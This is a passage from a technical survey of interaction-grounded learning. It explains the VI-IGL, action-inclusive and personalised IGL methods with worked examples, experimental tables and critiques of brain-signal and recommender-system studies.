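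Both versions satisfy the independence assumption and produce the same mixture of pictures: 81% thin zeros, 9% thick zeros, 9% thin ones and 1% thick ones. A clustering algorithm therefore forms the same groups in both. Whether it groups the pictures by digit or by thickness, it fails in the version where the other feature indicates the reward. More pictures do not help, and neither does knowing that 10% of the guesses are right, because ones and thick strokes each appear in 10% of the pictures.

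The system can use the contexts and actions to work out which feature of the feedback pictures indicates the reward. If that feature is the digit, a better policy gets more ones, but no policy can get more thick strokes. A decoder that responds to thickness has the same average output after right and wrong guesses, so its quality is zero and it scores zero when paired with any policy. Differences in the feedback that the system's actions cannot influence, even obvious ones, therefore don't raise the objective.

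The objective selects for something in the feedback that the policy can change. Under the independence assumption, that can only be the reward, but in contaminated feedback it can also be the trace of the action.

### A version based on mutual information

In 2024, Hu and colleagues proposed VI-IGL (variational information-based IGL), which uses a different objective. They search directly for a decoder that makes the independence assumption true, instead of relying on that assumption in a derivation.

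They measure dependence with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities *U* and *W*, it is

*I*(*U*; *W*) = sum over all *u* and *w* of *p*(*u*, *w*) × log₂ [*p*(*u*, *w*) / (*p*(*u*) × *p*(*w*))]

The fraction compares how often *u* and *w* occur together to how often they would if they were independent. If they are independent, every fraction is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the mutual information is 0. Conditional mutual information applies the same calculation within groups that share the value of a third quantity, then averages over the groups.

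In the digit task with random guessing, the feedback is always a one after a right guess (10% of rounds) and a zero after a wrong guess (90%). The mutual information between reward and feedback is therefore 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.81), or about 0.47 bits. The context and action together determine the reward, so their mutual information with the feedback is also about 0.47 bits.

Let *r̂* be the decoded reward. VI-IGL looks for the decoder that minimizes

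*I*(*y*; *x*, *a* | *r̂*) − *β* × *I*(*x*, *a*; *r̂*)

where *β* is a positive number that the designer chooses. The part before the minus sign is the leftover information: how much the feedback still reveals about the context and action once the decoded reward is known. It should be zero, because under the independence assumption the true reward accounts for the whole connection. The other part is the explained information: how well the context and action predict the decoded reward. It should be high, since whether a guess is right depends on the digit and the guess.

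The table applies this to four decoders that look only at the feedback, with *β* set to 10.

| Decoder outputs 1 for | Leftover information | Explained information | Objective (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 0.47 | −4.7 |
| Zeros | 0 | 0.47 | −4.7 |
| Thick strokes, unrelated to the reward | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Every picture | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

The correct decoder and its opposite score equally because of sign ambiguity, regardless of the number of actions. After training, Hu and colleagues break the tie by choosing the decoder that labels fewer than half of the random guesses as successes.

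In this table, the leftover information alone would identify the right pair. Hu and colleagues added the explained information because real feedback is noisy, and a decoder that minimizes only the leftover information may fit accidental features of the feedback. The extra term favours a decoded reward that the context and action can predict. In their experiments on clean feedback, accuracy was 55.7% with *β* at 0 and 81.6% with *β* at 10.

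### Min-max training

Calculating mutual information directly would require the probability of every possible picture. Hu and colleagues instead estimate it with neural networks that learn to distinguish real records from scrambled ones.

To estimate the leftover information, they take records of a context, an action and a feedback picture, and swap pictures between records that have the same decoded reward. A network, *G*, gives each record a number, and training adjusts *G* to maximize

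(average of *G* over real records) − (average of e to the power *G* over scrambled records)

The maximum of this quantity is the leftover information minus 1, and the constant doesn't affect training. If the decoder has captured the reward, swapping two pictures with the same decoded reward makes no difference that *G* could detect. If the decoder responds to stroke thickness instead, many swaps put a picture of a one after a wrong guess or a picture of a zero after a right guess, and *G* can learn to detect them.

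The decoder minimizes the same quantity that *G* maximizes, which makes this a min-max problem. Another network estimates the explained information in a similar way, and the decoder maximizes that estimate. The algorithm alternates between improving the estimates and improving the decoder. It trains a policy only after this, using an ordinary contextual bandit method with the decoded rewards.

With the two stages separated, the decoder no longer depends on an initial policy being better than chance. But the theoretical guarantee is weaker than the one from 2021. Hu and colleagues proved that, with enough data, some algorithm can get close to the best possible value of the objective. They did not prove that the resulting policy has low regret, or that their own step-by-step training finds such a decoder. They also note that the bound can require a prohibitively large amount of data for deep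 networks.

### Corrupted feedback

Hu and colleagues tested both methods on 60,000 random guesses, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the feedback pictures replaced by misleading or unfamiliar ones. They used four kinds of replacement:

- **Reward only:** a letter t for a right guess and a letter f for a wrong one.
- **Action:** the guessed digit plus 3 if the guess was right, or minus 3 if it was wrong.
- **Context:** the true digit plus 3 if the guess was right, or minus 3 if it was wrong.
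- **Context and action:** the sum of the true digit and the guess, plus 3 if the guess was right or minus 3 if it was wrong.

Digits wrap around after 9, so 7 plus 3 gives 0, and some replacements look like the opposite of the truth. With corruption by the action, for example, a wrong guess of 4 produces a one and a correct guess of 7 produces a zero. The letters depend only on the reward, so they do not violate the independence assumption, but the other replacements do.

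On clean feedback, VI-IGL reached 81.6% accuracy and the 2021 algorithm, E2G, reached 82.2%. The table shows accuracy on corrupted feedback, averaged over 16 runs.

| Replacement depends on | Method | 10% replaced | 20% replaced | 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | VI-IGL | 71.0% | 68.8% | 57.8% |
| Reward only | E2G | 25.0% | 18.5% | 16.8% |
| Action | VI-IGL | 73.6% | 64.1% | 42.8% |
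| Action | E2G | 21.6% | 15.1% | 16.4% |
| Context | VI-IGL | 72.1% | 62.7% | 51.4% |
| Context | E2G | 15.4% | 21.0% | 24.6% |
| Context and action | VI-IGL | 65.2% | 62.8% | 50.3% |
| Context and action | E2G | 20.6% | 17.2% | 18.5% |

The paper reports two of these figures inconsistently. For VI-IGL with 10% of pictures replaced, this section uses 72.1% for context and 65.2% for context and action, as given in the paper's main results and most of its other comparisons. The paper's comparison of decoder inputs gives 69.3% and 72.1% instead. The discrepancy does not affect the comparison with E2G.

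VI-IGL did much better than E2G in every corrupted setting, by margins too large to be chance. Differences between kinds of corruption are much less certain, because accuracy had standard deviations of 10 to 24 percentage points across runs. Hu and colleagues suspect that this variation comes from training several networks together and from the networks' random starting values. They note that Xie and colleagues reported a similar problem.

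It is harder to explain why E2G fell from 82.2% to 25.0% when letters replaced only a tenth of the pictures, because this corruption leaves E2G's independence assumption intact. Hu and colleagues argue that noise makes the feedback for right and wrong guesses hard to tell apart, but 90% of the pictures were still ordinary ones and zeros. A decoder that recognized those digits and ignored everything else would have had a quality of about 0.9.

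Such a decoder would be good enough in all of these tests. Even with 30% of the pictures replaced, a correct guess would produce a one at least 70% of the time and a wrong guess at most 30% of the time, so a policy trained on the decoded rewards would still learn to prefer the correct digit for every picture. The corrupted feedback therefore contained enough information to solve the task, and both methods probably performed worse mostly because they failed to find a good decoder. Running E2G repeatedly and keeping only the highest score would be a useful test of this explanation.

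The experiments also make VI-IGL look somewhat easier to use than it is. On clean feedback, accuracy was 69.7% with *β* set to 5, 81.6% with 10, 79.1% with 15 and 72.7% with 20. Hu and colleagues could see that 10 was a good choice because they knew the correct digits. A designer who never observes the reward couldn't compare accuracies and would have to choose *β* another way.

### What the decoder should see

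Hu and colleagues also tried a decoder that received the context and action as well as the feedback. It was less accurate, although the extra information might be expected to help, especially when the corruption depended on the context or action. Accuracy on clean feedback fell from 81.6% to 62.5%. With 10% of the pictures replaced, it fell to between 42.0% and 59.4%, depending on the kind of corruption.

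A possible reason is that the objective favors a decoder that ignores the feedback. If the decoder sees the action, it can output 1 whenever the guess is below five. The action then predicts the decoded reward perfectly, which gives 1 bit of explained information, compared with 0.47 for the correct decoder. The leftover information is still 0.47 bits, but this has little effect on the objective with *β* at 10. The objective is about −9.5, much better than the correct decoder's −4.7, even though the decoded reward is unrelated to whether the guess was right.

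Hu and colleagues proved a limit on how far such a decoder can violate the independence assumption, but the limit grows with *β*. With *β* at 10, as in this task, the limit is 5.3 bits of leftover information, more than any decoder could have. Accuracy stayed well above the 10% expected from chance, so training did not always end at a useless decoder, but nothing in the objective prevents it from doing so.

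Restricting the decoder to the feedback prevents this only if the feedback does not reveal the action. In the corruption tests, at least 70% of the pictures depended on the reward alone. When all the feedback contains the action, as in brain recordings of someone looking at the system's guess, a decoder can read the action from the feedback, and the same problem returns.

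## Guessing an imagined number from brain signals

In 2022, Xie and colleagues proposed a version of interaction-grounded learning that still works when the feedback contains the action. Their method, action-inclusive IGL, trains a separate decoder for each action. Each decoder compares only recordings that follow the same action, so the action cannot explain any difference between them.

The main example is a number-guessing task. A person imagines a 7, an 8 or a 9 while a scanner records their brain activity (the context *x*). The system guesses the number and shows its guess on a screen (the action *a*). The person sees the digit and judges whether it matches the one they imagined (the latent reward *r*), and the scanner records their brain activity again (the feedback *y*). Nobody tells the system which number the person imagined, and there is no calibration period with known answers.

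The recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. Xie and colleagues chose the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, because earlier studies had linked it to both processing numbers and noticing mismatches. A recording from there could therefore mix the person's response to seeing a 7 with their judgment that 7 is wrong. They describe a similar problem for doctors asking whether a patient in a coma is happy. The brain's response would reflect hearing the word "happy" as well as the patient's answer.

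### A weaker independence assumption

The method assumes that, given the action and the reward, the feedback is independent of the context. If the system shows a 7 and is wrong, the recording must look the same on average whether the person imagined an 8 or a 9. After a correct guess, the assumption holds almost automatically because the person must have imagined the digit on the screen.

The 2021 assumption was much stricter because it required the recording after a correct 7 to look like the recording after a correct 9, which is implausible if the recording also reflects the digit on the screen. Under the 2022 assumption, the response to an error can differ for each digit, and the recording after a wrong 7 can look exactly like the recording after a correct 9. The decoder can still tell these apart because its input includes the digit the system showed.

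### Why the original objective fails

The 2021 algorithm scores a policy and a decoder together as the policy's average decoded reward minus that of random guessing. Xie and colleagues show with a small example that this score fails when the feedback contains the action.

The context is a number from 1 to 10, with each number equally likely, and the action is a guess from the same range. The feedback is the guess itself if the guess is wrong, and the guess plus one if it is right. Only the last digit is kept, so 10 becomes 0 and 11 becomes 1. Feedback of 5 therefore means either a wrong guess of 5 or a right guess of 4. The guess and the feedback together determine the reward, but the 2021 decoder receives only the feedback.

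A perfect policy and random guessing both produce each feedback value 10% of the time. Under random guessing, for example, a 5 comes from a wrong guess of 5 in 9% of rounds and from a right guess of 4 in 1%. With any decoder, the average output is therefore the same under both policies, and the best policy scores zero.

A policy that always answers 1 is wrong 90% of the time, so 90% of its feedback is a 1. Paired with a decoder that outputs 1 only when the feedback is 1, it has an average decoded reward of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for random guessing.

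| Policy | Feedback the decoder treats as success | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Any set of values | 0 | 100% |
| Always answers 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Always answers 1 | 2 | 0 | 10% |

Xie and colleagues give a score of 0.9 for the pair in the last row, and the version in the conference proceedings has the same figure. This score does not follow from their definitions. Their calculation treats every guess of 1 as right, which would make the feedback always 2, but a guess of 1 is right only when the context is 1. The correct score is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Their conclusion still holds because the pair in the middle row beats the best policy by 0.8.

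The old objective rewards that pair here. The policy makes one feedback value as common as possible, and the decoder labels it a success, although under this policy that value always marks a failure.

### Covariance within one action

The remedy uses two sources of information about the reward. Before the system acts, the context gives some indication of whether a particular guess will be right. Afterwards, the feedback reflects whether it was. Under the assumption, the context and feedback are related only through the reward once the action is fixed. So if some function of the context varies with some function of the feedback for a fixed action, both must also vary with the reward.

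For each action, the algorithm therefore trains a predictor, which estimates the reward from the context, alongside the decoder, which estimates it from the feedback. It chooses the pair whose estimates have the largest covariance, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

Take the rounds in which the system showed a 7, and let *p* be the share in which 7 was right. Let *h*₁ be the predictor's average output when the guess was right and *h*₀ its average when it was wrong, and let *q*₁ and *q*₀ be the same averages for the decoder. Among right guesses, the context and the feedback are independent, so the average of the product is simply *h*₁ × *q*₁. Among wrong guesses it is *h*₀ × *q*₀. The average over all these rounds is

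*p* × *h*₁ × *q*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *h*₀ × *q*₀

The product of the two overall averages is

[*p* × *h*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *h*₀] × [*p* × *q*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *q*₀]

Subtracting this from the line above and collecting terms leaves

covariance = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*h*₁ − *h*₀) × (*q*₁ − *q*₀)

The algorithm cannot change *p*, which comes from the data. It can only increase the two separations, which measure how differently the predictor and the decoder respond to right and wrong guesses.

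If the person imagines each number equally often and the system guesses at random, a guess of 7 is right a third of the time. A perfect predictor and a perfect decoder each have a separation of 1, so together they score 1/3 × 2/3 × 1 × 1 = 2/9. In rounds where the system guesses 7, the displayed digit is always 7, so a decoder that reads only that digit always gives the same output. Its separation is therefore 0, and it scores 0 with any predictor.

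The predictor does not have to be very accurate. Suppose it outputs 1 in 60% of the rounds where 7 is right and in 40% of the rounds where 7 is wrong. Its separation is then 0.2, and the best possible score falls to 0.044, but the perfect decoder is still the one that achieves it.

If the context gives no indication of when an action will succeed, *h*₁ and *h*₀ are equal for every predictor and the covariance is always zero. In the answer-length example, this would happen if long answers satisfied 40% of readers regardless of what they asked. The method could then learn nothing about long answers, even though the gaze times for those answers fall into two clear groups.

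### Why each action needs its own calculation

Suppose the algorithm instead calculated one covariance over all the rounds, with a predictor and a decoder that both had access to the action. A predictor that outputs 1 whenever the guess is 7 and a decoder that outputs 1 whenever the screen shows a 7 would always agree. Their covariance would be 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9, the same as that of the correct pair.

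With ten digits, the correct pair would score 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while a wrong pair that detects guesses below five would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Keeping the actions separate removes this wrong solution.

Xie and colleagues derive the covariance through contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell real combinations of data from shuffled ones. Their algorithm minimizes the squared difference between the outputs of the predictor and the decoder on real records. It also shuffles the feedback among rounds with the same action and rewards disagreement on the shuffled records. Without this second step, the predictor and the decoder could eliminate the difference by both outputting 0 every time.

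For a displayed 7, a perfect predictor and decoder never disagree on real records. On shuffled records, one outputs "right" and the other "wrong" in 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of cases. A pair that always outputs 0 agrees on both kinds of record, so shuffling doesn't increase its error. The difference in squared error between shuffled and real records is twice the covariance, so the two descriptions lead to the same predictor and decoder.

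### Choosing the sign of each decoder

Inverting both the predictor and the decoder makes both separations negative but leaves their product unchanged, so the covariance doesn't determine which sign is correct. If each action has its own decoder, three digits give eight possible sign combinations.

Inverting a single decoder can lower the system's accuracy from 100% to 44%. Suppose the decoders for 8 and 9 are correct but the one for 7 is inverted. When the person imagines an 8, the system predicts that both 7 and 8 would be right, and when they imagine a 9, it predicts that both 7 and 9 would be. When they imagine a 7, it predicts that every guess would be wrong. If it breaks ties at random, it is right in half of the rounds with an 8 or a 9 and a third of those with a 7.

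The method prevents this by checking each decoder against the known baseline for its action. In the number task, random guessing is the baseline for all three digits. A guess of 7 is right a third of the time, so over those rounds a correct decoder averages 0.33 and an inverted decoder averages 0.67. The algorithm inverts any decoder whose average exceeds 0.5.

The rule depends on every guess being wrong more often than right, and this is less safe outside guessing games. Take the chat assistant from the answer-length example, whose short answers satisfy 80% of readers and whose long answers satisfy 40%. To give the predictor something to work with, suppose that half of the questions ask for a fact and half for an explanation, with the satisfaction rates in the table. (These rates are invented, like the original ones.)

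A designer who assumes that both formats mostly fail will use the same rule. The correct decoder for short answers treats 8 seconds of gaze as satisfaction and averages 0.8. The algorithm inverts it, so 5 seconds counts as satisfaction instead. The decoder for long answers averages 0.4 and stays as it is.

| Format | Question | Readers satisfied | Readers the system believes are satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
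| Short | Fact | 95% | 5% |
| Short | Explanation | 65% | 35% |
| Long | Fact | 25% | 25% |
| Long | Explanation | 55% | 55% |

Short answers are better for both kinds of question, but the system chooses long ones for both. It satisfies 40% of readers instead of 80%, the same loss as the naive learner that treated gaze as reward. The decoders separate satisfied from dissatisfied readers perfectly, and more data would not help. The designer needed to know that short answers usually succeed and long ones usually fail, which is much of what the system was supposed to learn.

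### The algorithm and its guarantee

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Take random actions and record each context, action and feedback.
2. For each action, find the predictor and decoder with the largest covariance.
3. Use the baseline to check each decoder's sign, and invert the decoder if necessary.
4. Add a decoded reward to every record.
5. Train a policy on these records with an ordinary contextual bandit algorithm.

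Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the resulting policy comes close to the best one available. Apart from the usual error of the bandit algorithm, its shortfall in success rate is at most proportional to

(1/Δ) × √(*K*³ × *D* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of random rounds, *D* measures how flexible the predictors and decoders are, and Δ is the separation that a good predictor can achieve for any action. Halving the shortfall takes four times as much data. The amount of data needed for a given shortfall grows with the cube of the number of actions, so going from three digits to ten multiplies it by about 37.

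One factor of *K* arises because random guessing divides the rounds among the actions. The other two come from the term *p* × (1 − *p*). If each of *K* actions is right equally often, this term is roughly 1/*K*, so a small error in the covariance corresponds to an error about *K* times as large in the decoder's separation. Reducing an error by a factor of *K* takes *K*² times as much data. Xie and colleagues note that the bound on the shortfall improves by a factor of √*K* if the predictors and decoders for different actions share no parameters.

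There must also be enough data to determine the signs. This takes longer when the baseline's success rate is close to one half, because the averages of the correct and inverted decoders are then hard to tell apart. The rate is 0.1 with ten digits, but with three it is 0.33, which is closer to one half.

The guarantee's proof sets *p* to 1/*K* for every action, which is true only if each action is right equally often. If one of ten actions is right in only 1% of contexts, its *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.0099 instead of 0.09. By the same reasoning, its decoder would need about 80 times as much data.

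The proof also assumes that each action has a perfect decoder, one that can always tell from the feedback whether the guess was right. The reward can still be random, because the feedback depends on the actual outcome. But in the live studies with robots and cursors, classifiers of error-related potentials were typically 70–80% accurate, so the theorem does not cover such signals. The covariance formula does not need a perfect decoder, and the method may still work with noisy signals, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

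### Tests on classification data

Xie and colleagues first tested the method on 271 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning problems. In each, the context is a set of measurements, the action is a guess at which of three or more classes they belong to, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess. No class made up more than half of any dataset, so a random guess was usually wrong, whichever class was guessed.

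The feedback was a pair of numbers, the guess and the reward, and the system had no information about what either meant. The researchers compared their method with the 2021 algorithm and with a contextual bandit that had access to the reward, and used linear models for all three. "Large" datasets in the table have at least 70,000 examples.

| Method | All 271 datasets | 83 large datasets |
|---|---|---|
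| Bandit with visible reward | 58.0% | 58.4% |
| Action-inclusive IGL | 35.7% | 50.1% |
| Always guessing the most common class | 25.3% | 22.6% |
| 2021 algorithm | 15.7% | 11.9% |

The 2021 algorithm did worse than always guessing the most common class, and its objective may be the reason. With ten equally common classes, a policy that always guesses the same class, paired with a decoder that detects that guess, scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A policy that is right 58% of the time, paired with a decoder that reads the reward, scores only 0.58 − 0.1 = 0.48. The objective therefore favours always guessing one class, but does not require that class to be the most common one.

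For action-inclusive IGL, this feedback is about as easy to decode as possible. Within one action, the first number never changes, so the decoder only has to detect the second. The gap between 35.7% and 58.0% probably reflects limited data and imperfect training rather than missing information. The individual datasets support this, and the examples below include small and large datasets with the same number of classes.

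| Classes | Examples | Visible reward | 2021 algorithm | Action-inclusive IGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 89.0% | 33.3% | 37.7% |
| 3 | 5,000 | 86.0% | 33.9% | 68.8% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 87.1% | 10.2% | 32.2% |
| 10 | 10,992 | 88.1% | 9.6% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 93.9% | 9.8% | 93.0% |
| 26 | 20,000 | 53.9% | 3.5% | 11.4% |
| 26 | 1,000,000 | 42.0% | 3.9% | 33.1% |

With ten classes, hiding the reward lowered performance by less than one percentage point when the dataset had a million examples, and by 55 points when it had 2,000. The researchers trained on 90% of each dataset, so each class in the smaller one received about 180 random guesses, about 18 of them right. A bandit with visible rewards performed well with the same guesses. The datasets also differ in difficulty, so the table cannot confirm that the need for data grows with the cube of *K*, but it does show that the method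 needs far more data than a system with visible rewards.

Xie and colleagues also returned to handwritten digits and made the feedback harder to interpret. Each picture showed the guessed digit plus 3 after a right guess and minus 3 after a wrong one, the same rule that Hu and colleagues later used for corruption by the action. A picture of a 5 could therefore follow a right guess of 2 or a wrong guess of 8.

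| Method | Feedback contains the action | Feedback depends only on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with visible reward | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Action-inclusive IGL | 83.6% | 86.1% |
| 2021 algorithm | 9.2% | 86.1% |

This is the better test of decoding, because each decoder had to learn to recognize handwriting. The 2021 algorithm's 9.2% is about what a constant guess would achieve, as expected from the modulo-10 example. When the feedback depended only on the reward, the new method, which allows for the action, was as accurate on this task as the old one. As future work, Hu and colleagues suggest extending their mutual-information method to feedback that contains the action.

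### The simulated brain test

Xie and colleagues generated 666 trials of the number-guessing task with a program that simulates fMRI recordings. Each trial had one recording for imagining a number, one for seeing the system's guess and one for judging it. Each recording had 64 values, one for each small cube of tissue in a 4 × 4 × 4 block. The imagining recording served as the context, and a weighted average of the other two served as the feedback.

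They repeated the experiment 20 times at each of three noise levels. Chance is 33.3%.

| Noise | 2021 algorithm | Action-inclusive IGL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32.6% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 33.8% | 76.6% |
| 10% | 33.3% | 64.3% |

The new method clearly separated the simulated judgment from the simulated sight of the digit, while the old one learned nothing. But accuracy fell quickly as noise rose. It also varied considerably between runs, since the standard errors of about 4 percentage points imply standard deviations of 16 to 19 points. One possible reason is that some runs ended with an inverted decoder for one digit, which alone would lower accuracy to about 44%. Xie and colleagues did not report results for a bandit with visible rewards on this test, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from decoding the feedback and how much from difficulty recognizing the imagined number.

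Xie and colleagues describe their simulation as realistic and based on real human data, which is true mainly of the noise. Their settings mostly follow *fMRI Simulator example script for multivariate analyses* (Ellis, 2018), a demonstration script for the simulator. The script measures the noise in a real person's scan, generates similar noise and adds an artificial signal. Each condition's signal is a pattern of random numbers, scaled by a response that rises and falls slowly after each event. If Xie and colleagues kept this part of the script, the simulated differences between a 7 and an 8, or between a match and a mismatch, came from random numbers rather than brain data.

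Patterns of this kind can be easy to distinguish. In Ellis's demonstration, an ordinary classifier trained on labelled events told two conditions apart with 100% accuracy. Xie and colleagues varied the noise, which may have made their task harder. Their simulation still does not establish whether real responses to a match and a mismatch differ enough for the method to tell them apart without labels.

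### When the imagined number reaches the feedback

The simulation also satisfies the independence assumption almost by construction, because its feedback combines only the sight of the guess and the judgment of it. A real person must keep the imagined number in mind to compare it with the guess, so their brain may still represent an 8 when the system shows a 7. The feedback would then contain information about the context.

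This could mislead the method. In the rounds where the system showed a 7, a predictor that detects an imagined 8 in the context and a decoder that detects the same 8 in the feedback would always agree. Each would output 1 in a third of those rounds, so their covariance would be 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9, the same score as the correct pair. The decoder would also pass the sign check, since it averages 0.33. The system would then learn to answer 7 whenever the person imagines an 8.

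With ten digits, the wrong pair would score higher than the correct one. If both functions detected whether the imagined number was below five, their covariance would be 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the true reward. In practice, the trace of the imagined number might be weaker than the response to a match, which would favour the correct pair. Their relative strength depends on the brain and can't be determined from the algorithm's logs.

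Slow signals make such a leak more likely. Ellis's script assumes that the blood response peaks four to six seconds after an event, and the response continues past its peak. Xie and colleagues adopted the script's timing of two-second events separated by seven-second gaps. They give the temporal resolution as 10 seconds, but this is probably a slip, because the script generates ten points per second. Someone using a working device would expect an answer sooner than these gaps allow, and the responses to imagining, seeing and judging would then overlap.

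Noise can also connect the context to the feedback. The simulator includes slow drift, and in the scan that Ellis used, much of the noise at one moment persisted into the next. If a drifting signal is high both when the person imagines a number and when they judge the guess, a predictor and a decoder can agree by tracking the drift. People's attention may also rise and fall this way.

Satisfaction might also have more than two levels. If someone imagines a 7, a guess of 8 might feel less wrong than a guess of 9, so the feedback would depend on the imagined number even among wrong guesses. Xie and colleagues consider only a reward of 0 or 1 and leave richer rewards for later work. With three levels of satisfaction, each decoder would have six possible labellings instead of two, and one average success rate would not generally be enough to choose among them.

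Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that a system can learn from feedback that depends on the context, but their proof assumes that the feedback doesn't also depend on the action once the context and reward are known. Neither method's guarantee covers feedback that depends directly on both the context and the action.

Researchers could test for the leak directly by telling participants which number to imagine. They could take the rounds in which the system showed a 7 and the person imagined an 8 or a 9, and train a classifier on the labelled feedback to predict which of the two the person imagined. If the classifier did better than chance on new rounds, the independence assumption would be false for that signal. Failure would be weaker evidence that the assumption holds, because a different classifier might succeed.

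### What a live test would involve

Nobody appears to have published a test of action-inclusive IGL on live participants. The simulated experiment's 666 trials contain 1,998 events at nine-second intervals, so a real person would need about five hours of scanning for three digits. If the amount of data needed grew with the cube of *K*, ten digits would take about 185 hours. Theoretical bounds are often pessimistic, so the true figure could be much lower, but even five hours is far longer than most calibration sessions.

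Xie and colleagues suggest that functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) would be more practical than fMRI. fNIRS measures changes in blood flow by shining infrared light through the skull, and the sensor can be worn as a headband. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded fNIRS from 25 people as they watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. The sensor covered the front of the brain, not the parietal cortex.

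The researchers trained classifiers to tell good performance from bad and reached an average F1 score of 67%. F1 combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. With three levels of performance, the average was 46%. Further training on a small amount of each person's data improved these scores by 17% and 41%, respectively. The signal lagged five to seven seconds behind events, so the researchers mostly used windows of that length.

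These classifiers learned from labels, so the study did not face the sign ambiguity, but it suggests how hard the decoding would be. The labels were based on the computer's behavior rather than people's opinions. When the robot arm performed worst, it moved abruptly and sometimes dropped or threw the block, so a classifier could score well by detecting the brain's response to a sudden movement, whatever the person thought of it. Action-inclusive IGL is meant to remove this kind of contamination.

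A follow-up by Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated arm. Each recording came from a movement that the person had watched or controlled, unlike the replayed recordings in the 2025 robot studies by Kim and colleagues. Adding the decoded signal to the robot's reward made little or no difference, but using it to adjust the robot's estimates of the eventual reward from each movement sped up learning.

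This gain shrank when Santaniello and colleagues added errors to the decoder's output, so they concluded that it came from the brain signal. The test shows that the decoder's output mattered, but a decoder that had learned to detect abrupt movements rather than people's judgments would have produced the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that their labels may not match what participants thought and that they have not solved the problem of the signal's delay.

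Action-inclusive IGL could not directly replace the labelled decoders here, because it needs a finite list of actions and many random attempts at each, while the arm's movements vary continuously. A designer could group similar movements and train one decoder per group. But movements within a group would still differ, and if the context influenced which of them the robot made, their traces in the recording would again link the context to the feedback. Smaller groups would reduce this problem, but each would need its own data and known success rate.

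## Recommending news and images to users who react differently

Action-inclusive IGL assumes that two people who are equally satisfied with the same item will react to it in the same way. Users of recommender systems often don't, since some click on nearly everything and others click only on what they want to read. Maghakian and colleagues therefore developed personalised IGL (IGL-P), which allows users to show satisfaction in different ways. The context *x* is the user, the action *a* is the item the system shows, such as a news story or an image, and the feedback *y* is what the user does next.

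### Why one reading of a signal does not fit everyone

Many recommender systems try to maximise the click-through rate, the share of displayed items that people click. Maghakian and colleagues cite one study in which older users clicked more than three times as often as younger ones, and another in which men were more likely than women to leave dislikes on YouTube. A click or dislike is weaker evidence of a user's preferences when that user clicks or dislikes often.

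People also click on things they turn out not to like. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, an earlier workshop paper by Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, cites laboratory studies of news reading and Spotify listening in which people disliked half of what they had clicked on. A common remedy is to count a click only if the person stays on the page for at least 30 seconds. But *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, by Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014), found that no single cut-off suits every page. MarTech's *Yahoo Scientists* reports that visitors to Yahoo spent longer on longer articles, up to about 1,000 words, and less time per article on phones and tablets than on desktop computers.

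Companies usually combine several signals using fixed weights. Facebook once counted an emoji reaction as five likes, and later gave more weight to comments. In their conference slides, Maghakian and colleagues give a 2023 formula from Twitter that weighted three signals at 27, 1 and 0.5. A fixed formula interprets an angry-face reaction the same way for every user.

### What the method assumes

IGL-P assumes that, given the user and the reward, the feedback is independent of the item. Under this assumption, someone who taps a heart on 90% of the sports stories they enjoy also does so on 90% of the political stories they enjoy. The assumption still allows another user to have completely different habits. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) gives the example of a dog that wags its tail when pleased and a cat that does so when annoyed.

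The table compares the three versions of IGL.

| Method | Besides the reward, feedback may depend on | Given these, it must not depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Original IGL (2021) | Nothing | User or item |
| Action-inclusive IGL | Item | User |
| Personalised IGL | User | Item |

Action-inclusive IGL and personalised IGL (IGL-P) can't replace each other, because each allows a dependence that the other rules out. Suppose 40% of users comment on every story, whether they like it or not, and 25% of users like a particular story. Action-inclusive IGL searches for the feature of users that covaries most with a feature of their feedback. For this story, the true reward gives a covariance of at most 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19, but detecting habitual commenters and their comments can give 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The algorithm would therefore treat a comment as approval. IGL-P would ignore these comments, because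 a habitual commenter is equally likely to leave one after any story.

### Predicting the item from the reaction

IGL-P trains a model to predict which item the system showed, given the user and the reaction. This is called inverse kinematics, a term from robotics for working out a robot's movements from its final position.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system showed item *a* is

P(*a* | *x*, *y*) = P(*a* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *a*) / P(*y* | *x*)

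Here P(*a* | *x*) is the prior, or how often the system shows this item to this user. The reaction could have followed any level of reward, so

P(*y* | *x*, *a*) = sum over *r* of P(*y* | *x*, *a*, *r*) × P(*r* | *x*, *a*)

The independence assumption reduces P(*y* | *x*, *a*, *r*) to P(*y* | *x*, *r*). Applying Bayes' rule again replaces P(*y* | *x*, *r*) / P(*y* | *x*) with P(*r* | *x*, *y*) / P(*r* | *x*), which gives

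P(*a* | *x*, *y*) = sum over *r* of P(*r* | *x*, *y*) × [P(*r* | *x*, *a*) × P(*a* | *x*) / P(*r* | *x*)]

The first factor is the reward decoder. The expression in brackets is the probability of the item given the reward. The reaction therefore helps identify the item only by revealing the reward.

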